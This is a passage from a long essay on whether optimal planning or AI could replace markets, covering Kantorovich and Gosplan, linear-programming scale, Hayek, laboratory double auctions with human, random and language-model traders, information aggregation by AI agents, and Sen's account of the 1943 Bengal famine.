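Kantorovich soon thought of applying the method to the whole country. According to *Programming the USSR* (Boldyrev and Düppe, 2020), he wrote a less mathematical account in 1942, which a friend sent to Gosplan, the state planning committee. Kantorovich recalled that a statistician at a meeting there objected that "the fascist Pareto" also talked about optimum. In 1944 the head of Gosplan's statistical agency told him that any practical use of the method was impossible.

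Kantorovich's supporters tried again in 1954, after Stalin's death, and promised the premier that optimal planning would raise national output by at least 50% to 70%. Gosplan's economists objected mainly that his multipliers gave value to machines and materials, while Marxist theory traces value to labor, and that the method required too much information and computation. Boldyrev and Düppe liken the second objection to Hayek's argument. The economists accepted the method for routing freight and cutting materials at the local level. Kantorovich renamed his multipliers "objectively determined valuations", partly to avoid speaking of prices. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. People list the steel industry's management system among his successes, but his biographers could not establish that even this system had used his model satisfactorily.

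According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a more ambitious plan in 1962, a nationwide computer network that would allocate resources without private property or market prices. The CIA set up a task force to study the threat. Glushkov argued that the network would pay for itself several times over, but it would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the authorities refused to fund it.

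The Soviet economy was planned, but nobody ran it on Kantorovich's mathematics or Glushkov's network, so its failure is weak evidence against optimal planning. It does show a problem that any optimal plan would have faced. The figures in *C* and *x* have to come from people who run factories. Shalizi writes that they "will straight-up lie to the planners" about what they have and what they can do, and he knows of no good mathematical remedy.

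Suppose the manager of Kantorovich's workshop reports that the automatic lathe can make only 60 of the second part a day, when it can really make 80. Using the false figure, the planner will set a target of 80 items a day, which the manager can easily meet because the workshop can make 86. The planner will also underestimate the lathe's shadow price, at 20 items a day instead of 26⅔, and may send the next automatic lathe to a factory that needs it less.

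In a market, a manager who hides capacity loses sales, and one who exaggerates a need for steel has to pay for the extra steel. These costs reduce the temptation to misreport but do not remove it. The canner in the tin example gained by understating its demand, but only because the market had just three buyers.

### From a thousand years to half an hour

Late in life, Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and expected a computer to solve its equations in under half a second. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi estimated how long it might take. The economist Alec Nove reported that in 1983 the Soviet Union had 12 million different products, counting each type of ball bearing separately. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a linear program with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, but Shalizi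 generously assumed one second.

But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, it has 12 billion variables. For the best general methods then known, the guaranteed running time grew roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of variables. A problem a thousand times larger would take about 30 billion (1,000^3.5) times as long, or roughly a thousand years instead of one second.

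Settling for a less precise plan would hardly help, because running time depends only weakly on precision. Computing only the prices and letting firms trade at them would not help either, because no known method finds the prices faster than the plan. Shalizi estimated that computers would need half a century of steady improvement to make up the factor of 30 billion.

It took 14 years to solve at least one problem of that size. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) used 76 graphics processors, the kind of chip that runs AI models, to solve a linear program with 13.6 billion variables in about 32 minutes. A problem with 1.185 billion variables, which had previously taken 21 hours on ordinary processors, took them ten minutes.

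Much of the gain comes from newer solvers that take many simple steps instead of a few elaborate ones that need a lot of memory. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), people long considered this approach too inaccurate for general use. The program starts with a trial plan and trial prices. It expands activities whose output is worth more than the resources they use and cuts back the others, then raises the price of any resource the plan overuses and lowers the price of any it underuses. This is close to Lange's trial and error, with a computer in place of the warehouses. The main difference is that prices respond to where the plan is heading as well as where it stands, which keeps the plan and prices from cycling as prices did in Scarf's example.

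The record is an imperfect test of economic planning because the researchers generated the problem artificially. It concerned the flow of many goods through a network, and each variable appeared in only about three constraints. A problem's size also doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to solve. Another of their problems, with 259 million variables, took more than ten hours. Of two problems with 32 million variables each, they solved one in eight hours and failed to solve the other. Planning week by week for a year would multiply Shalizi's 12 billion variables by 52, far more than in any problem they attempted.

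Production also has fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk burns much of its fuel whether or not the seats are full, and a linear program cannot represent that. No general method reliably solves large problems with fixed costs. Such costs also undermine the theorems in favor of markets, as Shalizi acknowledges. Still, computing is a far smaller obstacle to planning than it once was. Anyone who uses it to rule out planning now has to show that a real economy is more like the hard problems than the easy ones.

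### Who decides what things are worth

A faster computer would not help the planner choose *v*. Suppose Kantorovich's workshop sold the two parts separately. If the planner values them equally, the best plan is to make 230 of the second part and none of the first. If the planner values the first part three times as much as the second, the best plan is to make 120 of the first and none of the second. The mathematics is equally sound in both cases and does not determine which plan is better for anyone.

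Kantorovich avoided the question of what mix of goods to produce by having the planners fix the mix in advance, which in Shalizi's view has "all the advantages of theft over honest toil". Somebody still has to decide how many towels to make for each diaper. A firm can compare products by the profit they bring. A whole economy cannot use profit in the same way, since profit is a claim on goods that somebody else makes. Its planners would also be setting the consumer prices from which they calculated the profit. In his notebook *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated April 2025), Shalizi still names objectives, along with scale, as a basic obstacle to planning a good economy.

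Shalizi considers several ways of settling *v*. Nobody can form sensible preferences about millions of products in thousands of places, so a dictator would have to leave most of the choices to officials. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the details, which also requires value judgments. Even a plan that everyone supported might disappoint them once they had to live with it. The planners would need to find this out, and Shalizi thinks that "what sells and what doesn't" is the essential information. Unsold stock may be just as informative as prices. In a linear program, however, *v* is fixed before anyone buys anything, so a surplus of unsold towels doesn't change the plan unless somebody revises *v*.

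Hayek took up this question in the 1970s by distinguishing the market from a household or firm, which directs its resources according to one ranking of ends. The market order, which he called a catallaxy, has no such ranking. A baker and a customer can trade without agreeing on what matters in life, or even knowing each other's purposes. On this account, the market lets people get along without a common *v*, so no one has to find the right one.

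"Optimization" is then a loose word for what a market does. It fits the tin example, where the tin went to whoever would pay most for it, which maximized its total value as measured by what buyers were willing to pay. For a whole economy, under standard assumptions, an efficient outcome maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction. But the weights depend on who owns what, and nobody chose them as a goal. Shalizi adds that the resulting values "are not pretty", because they favor whoever has the money.

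The market argument is somewhat weaker if the market has no objective of its own. The market's record comes from many people pursuing separate ends, so it is little evidence about how a powerful optimizer would behave when given a single end. In this respect, an AI trained to score well on human ratings is more like Kantorovich's program, while many AI systems working for different people would be more like Hayek's catallaxy.

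### Can AI collect the knowledge that planners lacked?

Some economists think AI changes the other half of Hayek's case, the claim that local knowledge cannot be passed on to others. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a headquarters and local managers, as in a café chain. Each manager knows the neighborhood's tastes, and a café is useless to anyone who does not. If the manager cannot pass this knowledge on, it is better for the manager to own the café, since owners have more reason to keep learning. If AI can record the knowledge and share it, headquarters can own and coordinate all the cafés.

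In the model, coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that return that the manager could obtain alone. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this condition is met when coordination raises the return by more than 60%.

Headquarters can also handle only a limited amount of information. If it can track *K* of *N* identical cafés, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With *N* = 100, *K* = 10 and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 12. If AI lets headquarters track all 100 cafés, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

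Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart's head office decides what each store will stock. Firms have always planned on a large scale. Shalizi recalls a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them, and sees mostly green in capitalist and communist countries alike.

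But Walmart plans with an objective, profit, and its customers can shop elsewhere. The café model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as output. The AI it describes would help a planner fill in *C* and *x*, and perhaps forecast what people will buy, but would not settle whose wants should come first. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that machines are worse at predicting highly individual tastes, though they expect such limits to matter less as AI improves.

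In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that AI must centralize anything. He observes that the local side of a franchise is often already written down in an operating manual, while headquarters holds the know-how about marketing and supply chains. AI could give that know-how to a café owner, who might then leave the chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had allowed that knowledge could flow outward, but they still expect centralization to prevail where coordination matters a great deal, though their model does not show how often that is the case.

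Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke make a more basic objection in a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order*. They argue that a computer cannot gather prices as it might gather temperature readings, because a price comes into being only when people compete to buy something scarce. This is too strong as a claim about all prices, since Kantorovich computed prices for machine time that nobody had ever traded. But he could do so only because somebody had already fixed the mix of output and measured the machines, so the objection does hold for the figures a planner has to start from. Marginal Revolution adds that firms and individuals will have AIs too, and that the economy will become more complex as fast as any planner's AI becomes more capable. That is a good reason to doubt that one AI could predict an economy full of others, provided the others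 are free to act as they like.

The Cosmos Institute argues that some of the knowledge a planner needs cannot be put into data. A bank manager may sense that a borrower is hiding something without being able to explain how. The institute admits that people once made the same argument about driving, and that cars now drive themselves. It replies that reading people is a different kind of skill because it requires a stake in the outcome and a place in the community. The driving example is a reason to be cautious about that reply, since a system need not work like a bank manager to predict as well as one.

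Its stronger argument is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The company's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. No survey could have recorded that preference beforehand. An AI planner could run experiments, such as selling a new product in one city. But to learn from them, it would have to bring back customers' right to refuse a product, and something like profit and loss so that it stopped making products that failed.

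The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom the Cosmos Institute quotes, has suggested that AI "can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans". If so, it could know what each person wants far better than Gosplan did. It would still have to weigh one person's wants against another's, and even full knowledge of both does not determine how much weight each should get.

### A simulated contest

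*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with markets in simulated economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner receives demand data with an error of about 3%, calculates what every sector must produce, and prioritizes essential goods. In the market, 140 firms respond to changing prices over ten rounds. A "meta-market" variant adds smoother prices and more hedging. A scoring program then combines eleven kinds of harm, such as unmet demand, inequality and rights violations, using 25 different sets of weights.

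| Result (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ten initial economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Average loss, five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in every economy and under every set of weights. It kept its lead when a search program looked for disruptions that would make it lose. Fernández Salguero nevertheless concludes that the results do not establish that planning is better, because the design favors the planner. In a typical run, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firms, and none can enter. The planner knows which sectors supply which others, while the firms ignore those links. The simulation sets the planner's rights violations to zero whatever the planner does. The planner also follows a rule that pushes the supply of essentials toward 94% of demand,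 which the scoring rewards, and the markets have no comparable rule.

In the study, people who exaggerated their needs ended up worse off on average than those who told the truth, because an audit caught 91% of the exaggerations. But the auditor had an independent estimate of each person's true need, which Gosplan often lacked because only the factory manager knew the truth.

The planner also has an easier job than Kantorovich's. The simulation supplies the demand for each sector and a single way to meet it, so the planner only has to add up the inputs. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi had already criticized the computer scientist Paul Cockshott for treating this sum as the planning problem. The sum leaves out the choice of what to make and how to make it, which depends on *v*. A fairer contest would hide people's wants from both sides and let each try to discover them.

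### Hayek's argument cuts both ways

Critics of AI planning are defending markets, and most of them do not want to reassure anyone about superhuman AI. Their argument creates a problem for optimists who borrow it, as Andreessen does, because markets succeeded by using knowledge that nobody could gather. If no AI can ever hold that knowledge, a single powerful AI lacks the ability that markets relied on, and the record of markets gives little reason to expect the AI to serve people well.

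If an AI can hold the dispersed knowledge that markets use, it is more like a market, but Hayek's main reason for preferring markets to planners no longer applies to it. Such an AI could do what Gosplan could not, but like Gosplan, it would choose *v* for people who might have no way to refuse the result. Whether or not an AI can hold that knowledge, markets still show that superhuman collective optimization can serve people, but they don't give us reason to expect that an AI's optimization will.

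Duettmann, Miller and Peterson's design proposal avoids the dilemma by keeping the market and letting AIs trade in it. No single AI then has to hold all the dispersed knowledge, and nobody has to choose *v* for everyone. The proposal depends on whether costly bids, the right to refuse, and profit and loss still work when the traders are machines.

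## Laboratory markets: how little the traders need to know

Nobody can measure exactly how well a real market does, because nobody knows the most each buyer would have paid or the least each seller would have accepted. Since the 1940s, economists have avoided this problem in laboratory markets by assigning these amounts themselves. The experimenter makes up a good and gives each buyer a card showing what a unit is worth to that buyer. The buyer's profit is this value minus the price paid. Each seller's card shows a cost, and the seller's profit is the price minus the cost. Economists call these numbers induced values. Each trader sees only their own card, but the experimenter has seen them all and can calculate the most profit the group could make. Efficiency is the share of that maximum that the traders make.

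In many of these experiments, people trade in a double auction. Buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, everyone hears them, and anyone may accept an offer at any time. Most large stock and commodity exchanges use electronic versions of the same rules.

Suppose four buyers and four sellers hold the following cards, and each can trade one unit.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
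| Buyer's value | $10 | $8 | $6 | $3 |
| Seller's cost | $2 | $4 | $5 | $9 |

At any price between $5 and $6, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell. Payments only move money between traders, so the group's profit is the total value to those who buy minus the total cost to those who sell. These three trades give the largest possible profit, (10 + 8 + 6) − (2 + 4 + 5) = $13, and leave out the $3 buyer and the $9 seller.

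A fourth trade would make things worse. Suppose the $10 buyer deals with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $5 seller, the $6 buyer with the $4 seller and the $3 buyer with the $2 seller. Each pair can find a price that gives both a profit, but together they make only $7, an efficiency of 54%. If instead the only mistake is that the $6 buyer and the $5 seller fail to agree, the group loses just $1 and efficiency is 92%.

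### Smith's classroom markets

Edward Chamberlin ran the first such market at Harvard and published the results in 1948. His students walked around and haggled in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices were volatile and the students realized only a fraction of the possible gains. Vernon Smith, then an economist at Purdue University, changed the design so that everyone heard every offer and the students traded for several periods with the same cards, which let them learn from experience.

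Smith (1962) reported ten of these experiments in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*. In the first, 11 students were buyers and 11 were sellers. Each held a card that no other student saw, and the values on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. In theory, they should have made six trades at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth, while the typical distance of prices from $2.00 shrank from 11.8% to 3.5%.

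Smith reported prices, not efficiency, but he also recorded how many people traded who should have stayed out. In the fifth period there were none, and all six of the right buyers and all six of the right sellers traded, so the group earned the full $7.50 available. In the fourth period there were seven trades, because one buyer and one seller traded who should have stayed out. That cost the group at least 50 cents, so efficiency was at most 93%.

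Most of the other markets converged too, but some results depended on how the market was set up. When every seller had the same cost of $3.10, they held out together and the price stayed about 20 cents above the predicted level. Smith repeated that test with real money, including five cents for completing any trade, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. In another test, only sellers could name prices. The first buyers paid far too much, saw others pay less, and from then on refused high offers, which pushed the price below the predicted level. Smith concluded that even small groups tend strongly toward equilibrium if the organizer can prevent collusion and make every offer public.

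Smith later presented the laboratory record as a test of Hayek, calling the claim the "Hayek hypothesis" in *Markets as Economizers of Information* (Smith, 2010), which first appeared in 1982. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, defines it as the claim that people can realize a large part of the gains from trade even if they are few, set their own prices, know little beyond their own preferences and have nobody directing them. Smith surveyed the experiments and found strong support for it.

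Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors add a theorem that, with as few as two active buyers and two active sellers, any outcome with trade is a competitive equilibrium if each trader's offers are the best reply to everyone else's. The canner in the tin example gained by understating its demand because the sellers never tried a higher price. The theorem assumes traders know each other's values, though repeated trading can partly make up for not knowing them. In field experiments, which replace students with people such as professional dealers, the three economists found general support for Hayek. There were exceptions, and in some settings experienced dealers or published prices reduced the gains.

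### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with programs that picked their bids and asks at random. These "zero-intelligence" traders learned nothing and had no strategy. When they could bid anything, they made many bad trades. Gode and Sunder then added what they called a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking for less than their cost. Efficiency rose to nearly 100%. A 2007 paper that Sunder co-wrote puts the contribution of the auction's rules at over 90%.

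The four-by-four market shows why random bidding does so well. Under the restriction, the $10 buyer bids anywhere up to $10 and the $3 buyer anywhere up to $3. The $3 buyer can trade only with the $2 seller, and only if nobody else has made a better bid. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to get it without trying to. When the $3 buyer does trade, the others can still bring the total to $10, or 77% of the maximum. That is a bad result for a market this small, but still far better than the $7 from the badly matched pairs.

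Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this, partly because the programs' prices never settle. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 among the programs and 1.70 among people. A program that learned a little, by estimating from past offers how likely a new one was to succeed, reduced this to 1.74. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the unsettled prices to an imaginary wheat exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next $371 and a third $736, day after day.

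Their other objection is that the restriction describes the traders, who turn down any deal that would leave them worse off, rather than a rule of the market. An exchange can stop people from bidding money they don't have, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to them, because it doesn't know what that is. To enforce that limit, the organizers would have to interrogate buyers, search them and confiscate their spare cash. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, still credit the rules, provided that traders keep within them.

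I side with Gjerstad and Shachat here. The programs needed no foresight or goodwill, but they did have to refuse bad trades, and each needed an accurate card to do that. This matters for the market argument because a double auction can make up for people's poor bargaining but does much less for people who are wrong about what they want.

### Language models in Smith's market

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (September 2026) repeated Smith's first experiment with language models. They used the same 22 values and costs and told each model to maximize its profit. A round lasted up to 300 turns, and at each turn the software picked a random trader to make an offer. They ran the five rounds ten times with each of three models. Smith's students had an efficiency between 67% and 100% in the first period, since only five of the six right pairs of traders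 took part.

| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Distance of prices from $2.00, round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 67–100% | 100% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 20.1% | 15.6% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, steadily approached the equilibrium, and even its prices remained about three times as scattered as the students'. GPT-5.4 did worst, with an efficiency of 36% in the fourth round. Its buyers raised their bids and its sellers lowered their asks a cent at a time, and rounds ended with profitable trades still not made. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more willing to trade and would accept an offer about 50 cents away from the best one on its own side. GPT-5.4's traders also conceded too much at the start. Once the other side had named a price,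 they nearly always opened at their own limit, which would have left them no profit.

Struski and colleagues admit that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but say that a slow market wastes gains in the meantime. They also caution that they did not design the study to compare large models with small ones. The instructions may explain part of the gap between the models and people. Smith told his students to be willing to trade at their limit rather than not trade at all, while the models were told only to maximize profit. But GPT-5.4 also missed trades that would have earned both sides a substantial profit, and the instruction to maximize profit does not justify missing those.

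Gode and Sunder's random programs did better than this because they often made generous offers by accident. The language models used their intelligence to hold out for a larger share of the gains from trade, and some of those gains were lost as a result. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found the same problem in newer models. In their experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, which they couldn't revise. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on until the bid was lower than the ask.

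When the traders knew only how everyone ranked, Gemini 3.1 Pro realized 97% of the possible gains, Claude Opus 5.5 about 95% and Grok 4.7 about 97%. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 78%, 64% and 62%. For Claude and Grok, the prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, who could have realized over 99% of the gains, but buyers bid too low and sellers asked too much. In the four-by-four market, a buyer who values the good at $6 and knows that the seller's cost is $5 might bid $5.10, while the seller, knowing the buyer's limit, asks for $5.90, so they don't trade and lose the $1 gain they could have shared.

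Knowing less was an advantage in these auctions, but it isn't everywhere. When Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of models barter ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models find and complete better exchanges. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 97% result also suggests it can trade efficiently under rules that leave no room for waiting. An auction's success with human traders is therefore a poor guide to how it will work with AI traders, and designers would have to test the auction and the AI traders together.

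### Why a double auction finds the right price

Economists have relied on Smith's result for decades without a full explanation. Pennanen (2026), in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, offers one. Each trader in his model bids an indifference price, the most they could pay for a trade without ending up worse off. If *h* is what a trader holds, *x* is the trade on offer and *u* measures the trader's satisfaction, the indifference price is the largest payment *r* for which *u*(*h* + *x* − *r*) ≥ *u*(*h*). The auction carries out the trades with the greatest total surplus, and the traders then bid again with their new holdings.

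Suppose a farmer with plenty of grain would sell a sack for $2, and a baker with little would pay $8. After they trade one sack, the farmer has less to spare and wants $3 for the next, while the baker needs grain less urgently and would pay only $7. After a second sack, the figures are $4 and $6. Once both value another sack at $5, neither can gain from further trade. Both would then exchange grain for money at the same rate, which is Hayek's condition for the best use of resources.

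Pennanen proves the general result for many traders and many goods. No auction leaves anyone worse off, and the surplus still available never grows. Under fairly mild conditions, the holdings and prices stay within bounds, and any combination they keep coming back to is a competitive equilibrium. Scarf's prices could circle forever because nobody traded until the prices were right. In Pennanen's auctions, people trade along the way and use up the available surplus.

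The traders reach an equilibrium for the wealth they end up with, which may differ from what they started with. A farmer who sold the first sack for $2 stays poorer than one who held out for $7. The model also assumes that people bid honestly. Pennanen cites research suggesting that strategic bidding slows a market without stopping it, but the language-model results show how much a slow market can waste. Smith's students did not bid their limits either, and they began each period wanting the good again, so the model does not cover what they learned from one period to the next. It is better at explaining why trading uses up the available gains than at explaining how people learn to trade.

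### Pooling scattered evidence

Each of Smith's traders knew what the good was worth to them. A share, by contrast, will pay every holder the same amount, and each trader has only some of the evidence about how much. Suppose an election has three candidates, and half the traders know that A has lost while the other half know that B has. Their combined information shows that C has won, but no trader has enough information to work that out alone.

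Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder studied in 1988 whether trading could combine such evidence. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports that their human traders succeeded in some markets but not in others. One successful design let them trade a separate claim on each possible outcome. People who know that outcome A did not occur will sell the claim on A, so its price falls and other traders can infer what the sellers know. The paper also cites a study of 664 experimental markets by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

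Galanis gave the task to AI agents. Three agents took turns trading an asset that paid 1 if a company met its profit target and 0 if it did not. Whether the company met its target depended on three facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. A pricing program offered to buy or sell at every turn, and an agent thinking only of that turn would profit most by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability of a payout. The table shows how the price should move after each agent trades, and the probability that the final price in a typical market gave to the right answer.

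| Difficulty | Facts each agent sees | Asset pays if | Ideal prices | Median on right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | At least two are yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One | All three are yes | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One | All three are yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two | Exactly two are yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

All three facts were yes in every version except the medium one, where the third was no. In the easy version, the first agent sees a yes and moves the price to 0.75. The second agent can tell from the price that the first fact is yes, sees that its own fact is also yes, and moves the price to 1.

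The very hard version takes more thought. The first agent sees that the second and third facts are yes, and would have set the price at 0 if both had been no. Everyone can therefore infer from its price of 0.5 that at least one is yes. If the third fact were no, the second would have to be yes, and the second agent, who sees the first and third facts, would know all three and move the price to 0 or 1. It leaves the price at 0.5, so the third fact must be yes. The third agent, who could see only the first two facts, now knows that all three are yes and that the asset will pay nothing.

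Fully rational traders would reach the right price in all four versions. The eight models that Galanis tested in January 2026 did no better than a coin toss in the hardest one, even though it is a form of a well-known logic puzzle that they could describe when asked. More rounds and feedback from earlier markets did not help. Neither did letting the agents post messages, and in 99% of markets they withheld much of their private reasoning.

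In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where prices had previously been close to the wrong answer and were now near 0.5. People have a similar limit. In one experiment that Galanis cites, 93% of people acted rationally themselves, but only 22% could follow the fourth level of reasoning about what others know.

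Traders therefore need to be much more capable when a market has to pool evidence than when it allocates goods whose worth they already know. Sunder (2023) now makes a similar distinction himself, writing that some market outcomes hold up whatever the traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. Smarter AI traders might make prices more informative, and in Galanis's markets the more capable teams avoided the worst errors. But in the auctions, some of the most capable models used what they knew to bargain harder, which left everyone with less.

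### What the cards settle in advance

Laboratory experiments provide some of the best evidence for the market argument. Under the right rules, students and even programs that traded at random came close to the best possible result, though none of them were trying to help the group. But the experimenter enforced those rules from outside the market. In Smith's experiments, every deal was binding, nobody could take another person's money, and the goods were imaginary, so sellers could not lie about them. With theft and fraud ruled out, a trader far more capable than the rest could only bargain better.

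The experimenter also decided how much the goods were worth to each trader. Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors note that this departs from Hayek, who thought that people work out how much they value things partly by taking part in the market. Smith set that idea aside so that he could measure efficiency, and the numbers on his cards stayed the same however much the traders talked.

Suppose a seller convinced the $3 buyer in the four-by-four market that the good was worth $10. The three highest values would be $10, $10 and $8, and the price would settle between $6 and $8. Calculated from these values, the group's profit would rise from $13 to $17, and the market would look perfectly efficient. But the persuaded buyer would have paid at least $6 for something really worth $3 to them, and the $6 buyer would have gone without. The group's profit would have fallen to $10 if measured by what the buyers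 really wanted.

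## The Bengal famine and American food banks: whose wants a price counts

Every buyer in a laboratory market can afford to bid up to what the good is worth to them, because the experimenter funds the value on the card. Outside the laboratory, people can bid only with money they have. Suppose a hungry laborer offers a trader 5 rupees, all he has, for the trader's only sack of rice, and a cattle owner who wants it as feed offers 20. The trader sells the rice to the cattle owner.

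This sale is 100% efficient by the laboratory measure, because the sack went to the person who would pay the most for it. It is also Pareto efficient, because the laborer could get the rice only if the owner gave up something. But if the laborer had started with 25 rupees, he could have bought the sack for a little over 20. That outcome would also have been efficient, and the first welfare theorem does not rank the two.

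### How much each person counts

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, worked out how heavily a market counts each person. Let *U*ᵢ be person *i*'s satisfaction with the goods they consume, *x*ᵢ. Under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium makes the following sum as large as the available resources allow:

α₁*U*₁(*x*₁) + α₂*U*₂(*x*₂) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

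Each person's weight α is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the extra satisfaction they would get from one more rupee. The more a rupee matters to someone, the less weight their satisfaction gets in the sum.

Each person buys rice until a little more would satisfy them only as much as spending the money on something else. At that point, the satisfaction from one more unit of rice equals its price, *p*, times the satisfaction from one more rupee, δᵢ. If a planner multiplies each person's satisfaction by 1/δᵢ, another unit of rice adds *p* to the planner's total whoever eats it. Moving rice from one person to another therefore cannot raise the total, so the market has already reached the planner's maximum.

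Suppose the trader splits the sack between the laborer, who spends their 5 rupees, and the owner, who spends their 20. The laborer gets a fifth and the owner gets four-fifths. Suppose also that each person's satisfaction is the logarithm of their share, so that doubling a share always adds the same amount of satisfaction. A planner who gave the two equal weight would cut the sack in half. The planner would have to give the owner's satisfaction four times the weight of the laborer's to match the market's division. In a similar small economy in *The Economy's Potential* (2022), each consumer's weight is her share of total income. Negishi assumes that everybody has some income, which keeps every weight above zero.

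The people with low weights are usually poor, though a well-paid person with an expensive illness may also badly need an extra rupee. But to say that the market counts one person less than another, we need a common scale for their satisfaction, and the market does not supply one. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* discusses a nineteenth-century proposal to use the smallest difference each person can notice as the unit. By that standard, a society could follow "one person one vote", whereas competitive markets follow "one dollar one vote". People who reject such a scale can still see that the rice went to the cattle because the laborer had only 5 rupees.

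### Bengal in 1943

About three million people died in a famine that began in 1943 in Bengal, a province of British India. The official inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) found from the inquiry's own figures that the rice supply for 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. When he added wheat, adjusted for population growth and left out the extra imports that arrived late in the year, food per person was still almost 7% above the 1941 level.

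But rice had become far more expensive. The government was paying for the war partly by printing money, which raised incomes in the army, construction and war industries. Wholesale rice in Calcutta cost 13 to 14 rupees per maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August. Rural wages did not keep up. Sen found the wages of unskilled men in the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district and compared them with local rice prices. A seer is about two pounds.

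| Month | Daily wage, rupees | Rice, rupees per seer | Rice that a day's wage bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 5.3 pounds |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.0 pounds |
| February 1943 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.0 pounds |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.3 pounds |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.7 pounds |
| January 1944 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 3.4 pounds |

In May 1943, a laborer with a family to feed could buy 1.3 pounds of rice with a day's pay, if he could find work. Laborers earned much of their income at planting and harvest, and the winter harvest wages had been set without accounting for the spring prices.

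These people lost what Sen calls their exchange entitlement, which is everything they could obtain by trading what they owned. If *x* lists a person's possessions, including their ability to work, and *p* lists the prices, the person can obtain any bundle *y* for which *p* · *y* ≤ *p* · *x*. They starve if none of those bundles contains enough food, unless they receive charity or steal. A laborer in Bengal could work as hard in 1943 as in 1941, but his work no longer exchanged for enough rice.

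If this account is right, people who sold labor or services for money should have suffered more than people who grew rice, and the surveys show that they did. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of agricultural laborers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3% of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. In five villages in the Faridpur district, the famine wiped out 40% of laborers' families and 6% of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. By the summer of 1943, a barber could buy less than a fifth as much rice with the price of a haircut as in December 1941. As hunger spread, people also spent less on fish, milk and crafts, so those who sold them lost customers just as rice became expensive.

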